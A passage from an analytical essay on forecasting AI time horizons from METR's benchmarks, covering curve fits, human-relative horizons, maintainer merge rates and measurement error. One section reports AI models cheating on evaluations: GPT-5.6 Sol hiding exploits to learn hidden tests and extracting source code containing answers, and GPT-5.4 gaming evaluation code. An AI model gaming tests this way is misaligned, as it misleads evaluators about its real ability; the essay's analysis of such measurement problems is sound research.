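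With the straight line, horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss warns that this interval is too narrow because he treated the human times as exact. All four curves fitted about equally well. When he scored their predictions for left-out results, the totals differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. But they imply very different dates for long horizons:

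| Curve | 50% horizon of one month (95% interval) | 50% horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
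| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss links the 125-year threshold to the forecasting group AI Futures' definition of an AI that can automate coding. Without the S-curve, the average dates differ by 10 months for month-long tasks and by 31 months for 125-year tasks. For 80% success on a randomly drawn task, the differences grow to 21 and 44 months.

The power law gave no evidence that growth was slower than exponential. Yet the S-curve fits as well as the others, because a ceiling above all the current AIs has little effect on their results. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from his initial assumption because the data contained almost no information about it.

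The scores Moss used may also make the curves look more alike than they are. Leaving out single results is a weak test of a trend, since an AI's other results already show much about its ability. Hiding all the newest AIs and predicting their results from the older ones, as Epoch did, is much closer to forecasting.

Thomas Kwa replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Early data can rule out a curve that fits recent years. Suppose the doubling time fell smoothly from 8 months in mid-2023 to 4 months in mid-2025. If the trend is quadratic, the slope rose from 0.125 to 0.25 doublings a month in those two years, so it was zero two years earlier, in mid-2021, and negative before that. This would mean horizons were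 shrinking in 2019 and 2020, but they rose about fourfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Moss then refitted the curves to all of METR's AIs. The scores became even closer, within about 3 points, but the older AIs introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, so he saw little reason to go back that far for a forecast. Kwa's point still counts against a strong, smooth acceleration since 2019. It is much less useful for deciding what happens after a break, because earlier data can't be used to choose between a straight line and a curve that both start at the kink.

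Moss wanted to test a line with a break around the time of o1, but his original data did not go back far enough, and he left the broken line out of the later refit because the fits take so long to run. Epoch did test broken lines on METR's time horizons, and two separate lines predicted those horizons best. For now, that is better evidence about the trend's shape than the near-tie among Moss's smooth curves.

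### The argument for hyperbolic growth

A different argument for acceleration is based on the fact that people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AIs with METR's contractors instead of with a fixed success rate. The *human-relative horizon* is the task length at which the AI and human success curves cross. The AI is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

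If β is the steepness per doubling of task length, an AI's log-odds of success are β(log₂ h − log₂ t). Writing β_H and h_H for the contractors' steepness and 50% horizon, the two curves cross where

log₂ t = (β log₂ h − β_H log₂ h_H)/(β − β_H)

The AI's curve is normally steeper than the human one. If its steepness falls to the human value while its 50% horizon is longer than the human horizon, the denominator shrinks to zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. An AI can therefore overtake people at every task length on a finite date, even though its success rate still falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% horizon could reach infinity in this way only if the AI's success rate stopped falling with task length.

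GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the contractors, and the two curves crossed at about 4.5 hours. On an exponential fit, human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. For the human-relative horizons, a hyperbola had 99% of the AIC weight. For METR's 50% horizons, an exponential had 55% and a hyperbola 45%.

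The hyperbola reached infinity in September 2026. METR's contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks, so the analysis also included stronger human baselines. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 then seemed to confirm the argument earlier than expected. Its steepness was 0.40, almost the same as the contractors' 0.38, which put its human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes. The previous leader, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a steepness of 0.58 and a horizon of 440 minutes. According to the analysis, the new figure should not be taken literally. The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. If the steepness were 0.42 instead of 0.40, the horizon would be about 8 million minutes, tens of thousands of times shorter. If the human success rate on 16-hour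 tasks were raised to 50%, the horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 under the same assumption.

A commenter objected that steepness had no consistent trend before Opus 4.5, noting that the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons had moved up and down from one AI to the next. The reply was that OpenAI's models did show a trend, with a p-value of about 0.04, but the trend across all companies became statistically significant only once Opus 4.5 was included. The original analysis also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by its own account the AIC result is sensitive to such choices.

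A more serious problem is that the argument depends on each AI's own steepness, which is the least reliable part of METR's fit. METR also published these results before correcting the regularization mistake. If every AI has the same steepness, as in the curves that predicted better, β − β_H never shrinks, so human-relative horizons grow exponentially and never reach infinity.

With a shared steepness of 0.6, each doubling of the 50% horizon adds 0.6/(0.6 − 0.38), or about 2.7, doublings to the crossing point. A 50% horizon that doubles every 6.8 months therefore produces a human-relative horizon that doubles every 2.5 months. Most of the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months comes from the new definition, and would appear even if the AIs' underlying progress had never changed pace.

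## Testing whether a more realistic measure runs parallel

A discount delays a forecast if it is constant and changes the forecast's slope if it drifts over time. Forecasters can test for drift by scoring the same AIs on two measures, one easy to collect and one closer to real work, and checking whether the gap between them changes with release date.

### The paired test

Suppose an AI has a horizon of hᵢ on the standard measure and rᵢ on the more realistic one. Its discount, in doublings, is

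dᵢ = log₂ hᵢ − log₂ rᵢ

Fitting a straight line to the discounts of all the AIs gives

dᵢ = m + g × (tᵢ − t̄)

Here m is the average discount, so the factor k is 2^m, and g is the drift in the discount. If the discount is constant, g is zero. The standard error of g has the same formula as for the slope of any trend line, with the residual spread being the scatter of the discounts around their own line.

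Kwa and colleagues scored six AIs on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, which is enough to try the test. On average, the horizons on METR's tasks are 2.7 times as long, but g is −2.9 doublings a year (95% interval −5.1 to −0.6). The drift is large enough that the interval excludes a constant ratio even with only six AIs.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because an AI's general strength affects both of its scores. Claude 3 Opus was weak for its release date, 0.6 doublings below the trend on METR's tasks and 1.4 below on SWE-bench. Subtracting one score from the other leaves a deviation of 0.8. For all six AIs, fitting the two trends separately and comparing their slopes would give a standard error of about 1.2 doublings a year, compared with 0.8 for the paired test. If both measures use the same tasks, the effect of an unusually easy or hard selection also largely cancels. Pairing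 does not remove errors that affect only one measure.

A result compatible with zero drift may also be compatible with a large drift. A drift of 1 doubling a year is enough to turn a measured doubling time of four months into six, but a test with a standard error of 0.8 would usually miss it. With the same scatter, ten AIs spread evenly over two and a half years would reduce the standard error to about 0.3, which would usually be enough to detect such a drift. We should therefore check whether the interval for g excludes every drift large enough to change the forecast.

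### The maintainer study

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) as a success if it passes a set of automated tests. The maintainers who decide whether to merge a patch into a real project also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that AIs had written for SWE-bench.

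METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five AIs released between June 2024 and September 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the automated tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether good patches sometimes fail the tests, and found that this happened for only one of 27 issues. It therefore assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

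The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They had no automated checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AIs' merge rates by 68%, so that an AI whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

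On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate (standard error 2.7), and the gap widened by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). The gap is thus about nine standard errors from zero, but its growth rate is fewer than two standard errors from zero. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not set a record on the benchmark, the estimated widening fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1).

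The three projects also disagree about the trend:

| Project | Average gap, points (standard error) | Widening, points a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap is large on all three, but it narrowed on scikit-learn and widened on the other two. METR therefore considers the gap well established but its growth only weakly supported.

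The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help to explain how the gap between pass rate and merge rate can widen while AI improves. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on many issues where the older AI had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Those patches were better than the older AI's, but they raised the pass rate without raising the merge rate.

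The AIs had one attempt at each issue, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and project standards, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what these AIs can do. So the discount may depend on how people use an AI as well as which AI they use.

### Gaps in points, ratios and odds

Suppose maintainers always merge half as many patches as pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 34% to 71%, the merge rate rises from 17% to about 35%. The gap between the two rates grows from 17 points to about 35, even though their ratio stays at one half. Over the 15 months of METR's study, the gap would widen by about 14 points a year, which is more than METR observed.

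The published pass counts, average gap and difference in slope are enough to reconstruct METR's two trend lines. At the ends of the period, they give:

| | June 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated pass rate | 34% | 71% |
| Adjusted merge rate | 17% | 42% |
| Gap | 17 points | 29 points |
| Merge rate divided by pass rate | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Odds of passing divided by odds of merging | 2.4 | 3.3 |

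The gap widened in percentage points and in odds, but the merge rate rose slightly as a share of the pass rate. Someone who measures the discount as a ratio of success rates would conclude that AI was catching up with the maintainers' standard.

None of these changes is clearly more than noise. If the ratio stayed at its average of 0.57, the gap would widen by about 12 points a year, or by about 5 if the odds ratio stayed constant instead. The observed widening of 9.6 points a year is within one standard error of both. The data are mainly evidence against a gap that stays constant in percentage points, which there is no particular reason to expect.

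METR's adjustment for human patches shows the same dependence on scale. Dividing every merge rate by 0.68, the merge rate for human patches, reduced the estimated widening of the gap from 15.5 to 9.6 points a year. The division could not have changed a trend in the ratio, because a constant factor cancels. The human merge rate comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Across that range, the estimated widening runs from about 5 to 12 points a year, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

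Odds are the natural scale for forecasting time horizons, because METR's success curve is a straight line when log-odds are plotted against log task length. If every AI's curve has steepness β under both standards, making a horizon k times shorter divides the odds of success by k^β at every task length. Shortening every horizon by the same factor therefore gives a constant odds ratio, which is compatible with METR's results.

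### Horizons under the two standards

METR also fitted a success curve for each AI under each standard, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long the issues take people. This allows the paired test to be applied AI by AI:

| AI | Issues passed, of 95 | Horizon, automated tests | Horizon, maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
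| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

The average discount is 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.4. It grows by an estimated 1.9 doublings a year, with a 95% interval of −0.6 to 4.5, so it could be shrinking slowly or growing so fast that horizons under the maintainers' standard are getting shorter. At the central estimates, horizons double every 4 months under the automated tests and every 14 months under the maintainers' standard.

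METR reports a similar difference in doubling times, 9.8 months, with an interval so wide that METR finds it hard to take seriously. At one end of the interval, the maintainers' doubling time is 158 months longer. The interval is this wide partly because a doubling time goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero. Regressing the log ratios avoids that problem, but the sample is still only five AIs.

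Two of the five AIs account for most of the drift in the ratio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the smallest ratio and GPT-5 the largest, while the other three have ratios of 5, 9 and 6, with no clear trend. Both extremes depend on a maintainer horizon of 2 minutes, which is extrapolated from the fitted curves because even the easiest SWE-bench issues are assigned 3.9 minutes. GPT-5's ratio may also reflect its developer more than its date, since the maintainers found its code quality much worse than that of the Anthropic AIs.

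Here too, an error in the human times could exaggerate both the discount and its growth. Correcting SWE-bench's annotated times with the γ of about 0.40 from the contractors' attempts multiplies every log ratio by 0.40. This lowers the average discount from 6.4 to about 2.1 and the drift from 1.9 doublings a year to 0.8.

Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argued that gaps of two to ten times close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. This is right if the gap is constant. The maintainer horizon would rise from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes to 50 minutes in about 11 months at the pace of the automated tests, but it would take three years at the pace estimated from the maintainers' own decisions.

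### Whether merge rates rose at all

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* looked only at the merge rates and reached the much more pessimistic conclusion that AIs had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared a rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a flat line. For each shape, it left out one AI at a time, fitted the shape to the other four and predicted the missing merge rate. The mean squared error was 0.0129 for the rising line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the flat line. The post based its conclusion on the two shapes with the lowest errors, which are both flat after early 2025.

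With five AIs, however, this test favours a flat line even when there is a moderate trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next AI. When it is left out, the rising line must extrapolate back over that gap, and its error is about six times Sonnet's distance from the rising line through all five AIs. The flat line's error is only 1.25 times Sonnet's distance from the flat line through all five. If the AIs scatter around a real trend by 7 points, the flat line is expected to predict better unless the merge rate rises by more than about 13 points a year, which is about how fast METR's line for the unadjusted merge rates rises.

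Sampling noise alone would produce a scatter of about 4 points, and the AIs also differ in ways unrelated to their dates. They come from two companies, and the Anthropic AIs include both the mid-sized Sonnet and the larger Opus. Within the Sonnet line, the maintainer horizon rose from 2 minutes to 6 and then to 8.

Still, the same procedure clearly finds a trend in the automated pass rates, where the error is about 0.003 for a rising line and 0.027 for a flat one. So the merge rates give weaker evidence of progress than the pass rates do. That doesn't establish that the two trends differ, because the reanalysis fits the merge rates on their own and never tests the difference. The reanalysis also provides no evidence about AIs released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Entropic Thoughts acknowledges.

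Adding newer AIs to the same comparison would be of limited use because they already pass nearly all the issues. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 passes 98% of the SWE-bench issues that should take a person under 15 minutes, 97% of those that should take up to an hour, and 90% of those that should take one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol passes at least 95% in every category. Since these pass rates can barely rise further, any rise in the merge rate would narrow the gap in percentage points, even if progress on harder issues still looked much faster under automated tests than under review. A useful follow-up would need issues that the newest AIs often fail.

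### Messier tasks

Real work is often *messy*, meaning that the goal is vague, feedback is poor, a mistake has serious consequences or the situation changes while someone is working. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such properties and counted how many each task had. The average was 3.2, and no task had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

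AIs did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Each additional messiness property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But the trend was similar on messy and clean tasks. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner halves.

This supports a constant discount, or even a shrinking one. If success rose from 20% to 60% on messy tasks and from 40% to 80% on clean ones, both groups would gain 40 percentage points and their odds of success would grow sixfold. The ratio of the messy success rate to the clean one would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The messy tasks would not have fallen behind on any of these three scales.

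But the evidence covers only mildly messy tasks. Extending the linear estimate from the average task to writing a research paper, with a messiness score of 9, would lower the predicted success rate by 47 percentage points, and the estimate isn't reliable that far out. Kwa and colleagues also chose properties that they expected to be difficult for the AIs of the time. Later AIs may handle those well and struggle with others, so the same messiness score could lower the success rate by a different amount in a few years.

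### Contractors and maintainers

The discount can also come from the choice of people whose times set the task lengths. Kwa and colleagues took five issues from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers and outside contractors each attempted some of them, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
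| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 9-2 | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as one would predict from the contractors' times, and less often than one would predict from the maintainers' times. On issue 11, which required adding simple comments to ten Python files, no AI fully succeeded in about 30 runs. An AI with a one-hour horizon on METR's scale may therefore be unable to do work that takes a maintainer an hour in a codebase they know well.

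If the ratio were the same for every task, it would be a constant discount, and METR's slope would also apply to maintainers' work. But the table fits a fixed amount of extra time better than a constant ratio. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every issue, perhaps because they had to learn the codebase first. Subtracting 80 minutes would turn a two-hour horizon on the contractors' scale into 40 minutes on the maintainers', a factor of three, and a 12-hour horizon into 10 hours 40 minutes, a factor of only 1.1. The discount would then shrink as horizons grew, and AI would be improving faster on the maintainers' scale than on the contractors'.

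That is a lot to conclude from four issues, especially since the contractor's work on issue 8 still needed changes before merging, and a finished version would have taken longer. Bigger projects may also require more background knowledge, in which case the extra time would grow with the task. The comparison helps estimate the discount's size, but it cannot show whether the discount is constant, because neither set of human times depends on when an AI was released.

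### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR's own software tasks were near the middle of that group.

On OSWorld and WebArena, where an AI operates a computer's graphical interface or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so the gap looks like a constant factor. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at a four-month doubling time. METR likewise describes computer use as about two years behind.

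The data are much weaker than in the maintainer study. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not estimate each AI's steepness and assumed the average from its own tasks. The same assumption made horizons on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, appear to grow faster than they did when METR used separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, so it may also have affected the OSWorld trend. OSWorld's developers also attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a large part of the discount could disappear quickly if AI developers fix that weakness.

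Progress in self-driving does not appear to run parallel to progress on software tasks. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's driving software grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with about 3 for software tasks at a four-month doubling time. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons would double roughly every five months, which rules out a constant factor if the estimates are even approximately right. METR used a separate method for driving, though, which may account for some of the difference.

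Nearly all of these comparisons are between benchmarks. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in its domain, partly because developers can easily run and score it, and so train for it. METR doesn't know how large the gap is, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. People may also tend to publish benchmarks in areas where AI is about to improve, which would make fast growth look more widespread than it is.

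### AIs with and without written reasoning

The horizons of reasoning models differ from those of other AIs in both level and slope. Epoch AI found a two- to threefold difference in slope. If, in line with that, horizons double every 4 months with written reasoning and every 8 to 12 months without it, the ratio between them doubles every 6 to 8 months. A forecast for tasks that leave no room for written reasoning therefore could not divide METR's trend by a fixed number.

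But this comparison is between different AIs, so it lacks the main advantage of pairing. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning around the same time, and any of these changes could have steepened the trend. A paired test would run each AI on the same tasks with its written reasoning on and then off. If the log ratio still rose with release date, the growing advantage would have to come from how newer AIs use their reasoning, because their other abilities would be present in both runs.

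## Correcting errors that fall mostly on the newest AIs

An error in one AI's horizon changes the slope most if that AI is among the oldest or newest, and not at all if it came out in the middle of the period. Statisticians call this influence *leverage*. It matters here because the newest AIs are also the hardest to measure.

### How far the last point tilts the line

If one AI's log₂ horizon changes by e doublings, the fitted slope changes by

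e × (tᵢ − t̄) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

In the earlier example, seven AIs are spread evenly over 15 months and the fitted doubling time is four months. The last AI came out 7.5 months after the average release date, and the squared deviations from that date sum to 175, so each doubling of error in its horizon changes the slope by 7.5/175, or 0.043 doublings a month. Cutting that horizon by 40% removes 0.74 doublings, which lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.218 doublings a month and raises the doubling time to 4.6 months.

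| Horizon cut by 40% | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| First AI | 3.6 months |
| Fourth AI | 4.0 months |
| Sixth AI | 4.4 months |
| Seventh AI | 4.6 months |
| Sixth and seventh AIs | 5.1 months |

Correcting an error in only the last horizon can delay a forecast more than correcting the same error in all seven. Cutting every horizon by 40% is a constant discount, which delays every threshold by 2.9 months. Cutting only the last one delays the forecast for month-long tasks by 4.2 months and for year-long tasks by 6.3 months, because it flattens the trend line as well as lowering it.

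Such an error is hard to detect from the scatter around the line, because the line shifts by almost half the error at the last AI, leaving only 54% as a residual. A longer window helps much more. With 25 AIs over five years, the same 40% cut would change a four-month doubling time by about a day.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

To estimate a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. TH1.1 has only five tasks of 16 hours or longer. METR reported the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to the chart in May 2026, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

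Suppose the five longest tasks all took 16 hours and alone determined the horizon. With a steepness of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, an AI that passed three of them would have a horizon of 31 hours, one that passed four would have a horizon of 161 hours, and one that passed all five would have no finite estimate. The real fit also includes shorter tasks, which limit these swings, but the upper end of the interval still depends on very few failures. Opus 4.6's interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.5 times its 12-hour estimate. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

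Forecasters can treat "at least 16 hours" as a *censored observation*, which means that they know the horizon lies above some value but not where. In an ordinary fit with normally distributed scatter, an AI with a measured horizon contributes

−(yᵢ − a − b tᵢ)² / 2s² − ln s

to the log-likelihood, where a and b are the intercept and slope of the trend line and s is the scatter. A censored AI contributes

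ln Φ((a + b tᵢ − L) / s)

instead. L is log₂ of the lower bound, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the trend through the first six AIs in the example implies 32 hours for the seventh, which METR reports as at least 16. Treating that as exactly 16 hours puts the last point one doubling too low and lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.8 months. In the censored fit, with a scatter of half a doubling, the line gives the seventh AI a 98% chance of exceeding 16 hours, so the lower bound barely changes the slope. If the first six had implied only 8 hours, the lower bound would have raised the line.

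The method depends on the assumed scatter and on a firm lower bound. Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a firm lower bound. Even if it were, it would be weak evidence of acceleration, because a 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 16 hours in less than two months.

Leaving out the newest AIs is simpler, but it discards the data points with the most leverage on the slope. Dropping the seventh AI from the example raises the slope's standard error by about a quarter. If forecasters drop an AI because its horizon was too long to measure, they also bias the trend, since it loses its highest points. Refitting without the newest AIs is still useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about METR's study of Anthropic. Someone who looked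 only at the public models could argue that progress stepped up once at Mythos and then continued at the old rate, but the newer internal models don't fit that pattern.

Longer tasks would be the best remedy, though they are expensive to build and time. METR found that intervals for recent AIs tightened significantly when it doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

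### Public tasks and private tasks

Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of RE-Bench. The public tasks are 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. The published versions carry a request not to train on them, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't. Barry's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks.

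The private-only horizon is a poor test of *contamination*, where an AI has seen a task or its solution during training. All of RE-Bench is public, so leaving out the public tasks also removes a whole type of research problem. Because Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems generally, its RE-Bench results could reflect a real but narrow skill. A better test would check whether Opus 4.6 does equally well on private optimisation problems of similar length.

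The gap between the full-suite and private-only horizons affects the recent slope, whatever its cause. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every 3.1 months on the full suite. Using the private-only horizon for Opus 4.6 and leaving Sonnet's unchanged gives a doubling time of 3.9 months. Adding Barry's correction for noise in the task lengths lowers the private-only horizon to 5.3 hours and lengthens the doubling time to about 4.5 months.

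A fixed set of private tasks would make contamination less likely for every generation of models. But private tasks are harder for outsiders to check, and to test an open-weight model on them, METR has to find a provider that promises not to retain them. A fixed set also saturates as models improve. In TH1.1, using only private tasks would exclude the only tasks of eight hours or more that appear to have human times.

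### Cheating in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran TH1.1 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

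The horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That is a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if capability doubles every four months. If the last of the seven AIs in the example was on the trend line when METR counted cheating as failure, counting cheating as success would shorten the fitted doubling time from 4.0 months to 2.2 months.

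Counting cheating as failure assumes that the AI could not have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes wrong. Counting it as success measures skill at beating the test along with skill at the task. Excluding runs with cheating is neutral only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but an AI may cheat more often when it is stuck. Excluding them also left no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit was more than five years of full-time work.

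METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing AIs. That is a reasonable way to judge the model, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol cannot serve as independent evidence for the trend.

Forecasters should therefore fit the line twice, once with cheating scored as failure and once with it scored as success. If the two slopes are similar, cheating has little effect on the forecast. If they differ, the forecast range will be very wide, and even that range accounts only for the cheating METR detects. The standard method counts undetected cheating as success, so the true value could be below 11.3 hours.

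The error could also grow with time. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under standard scoring and 13 hours if exploits count. Counting exploits therefore multiplies its horizon by 2.3, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often an AI cheats.

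### Training on tasks that a program can grade

METR's tasks need automatic scoring, and developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises and a program rewards successful attempts. In his January note for METR, Kwa points out that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. To build a test that doesn't overestimate real-world ability at all, METR would have to make environments more realistic than the AI companies' own, which is hard.

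If this training improves test results faster than it improves real work, the discount will change over time. AI companies also have strong incentives to do well on METR's chart. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. Infobae reports that METR warned, in its study of Anthropic, that the company's index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

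METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, AIs designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one date, so we cannot infer from them whether it is widening.

In OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks, success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two March rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. The October rates give about 2 hours 13 minutes. This growth implies a doubling time of five months, not far from the four-month estimates for METR's tasks.

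The 80% horizon, by contrast, rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter, with a steepness of 0.66 instead of 1.0. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's trend. But if steepness were the same in both months, both horizons would have doubled about every three and a half months. The evidence for a widening gap therefore depends heavily on steepness, which cannot be estimated well from two success rates a month.

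The mix of work may have changed too. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The success rates understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as AIs improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to pick jobs that suit an AI.

Tests with human graders would reduce the dependence on automatic scoring. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September using five tasks, including a dataset of conceptual arguments and a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tests give a broader picture of one AI, but they can't yet be used to estimate a slope because there is no long series of older AIs' results to compare.

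### Changes in tools, budgets and prompts

An AI's horizon also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR tests each new AI on a small development set, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures before it runs the main tasks. It then checks whether the AI had a large enough token budget, which limits how much text the AI can process and write.

Better preparation for newer AIs would make the trend too steep. For example, if improved tools steadily lengthened measured horizons by a total of 50% over 15 months, a measured doubling time of four months would have been 4.7 months with tools held fixed. The trend would be too shallow if METR uses a scaffold that suited older AIs, or if a token limit stops newer ones before they can finish long tasks.

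Running old and new AIs with the same tools and budget separates improvement in the AIs from the effects of better tools and larger budgets. METR did part of this for TH1.1 by retesting 14 older AIs on the new suite. But developers withdraw old AIs, repeated runs cost money, and an older AI may perform poorly with a modern scaffold because it wasn't trained to use one. The right comparison also depends on the forecast. Someone predicting what people will be able to do with AI should include improvements in tools, provided those improvements will continue.

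### Fourteen tasks and the shape of the trend

In late 2025, the pseudonymous writer shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that people were concluding far too much from a handful of tasks. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published descriptions of HCAST's tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a company could collect similar problems and train on them. It might even do so without meaning to raise its models' horizons, since AI companies want to improve these skills anyway.

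Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours but none on tasks of two to four hours, which pulled its 50% horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, a change in that policy would have raised the next AI's horizon without a comparable improvement in other software work.

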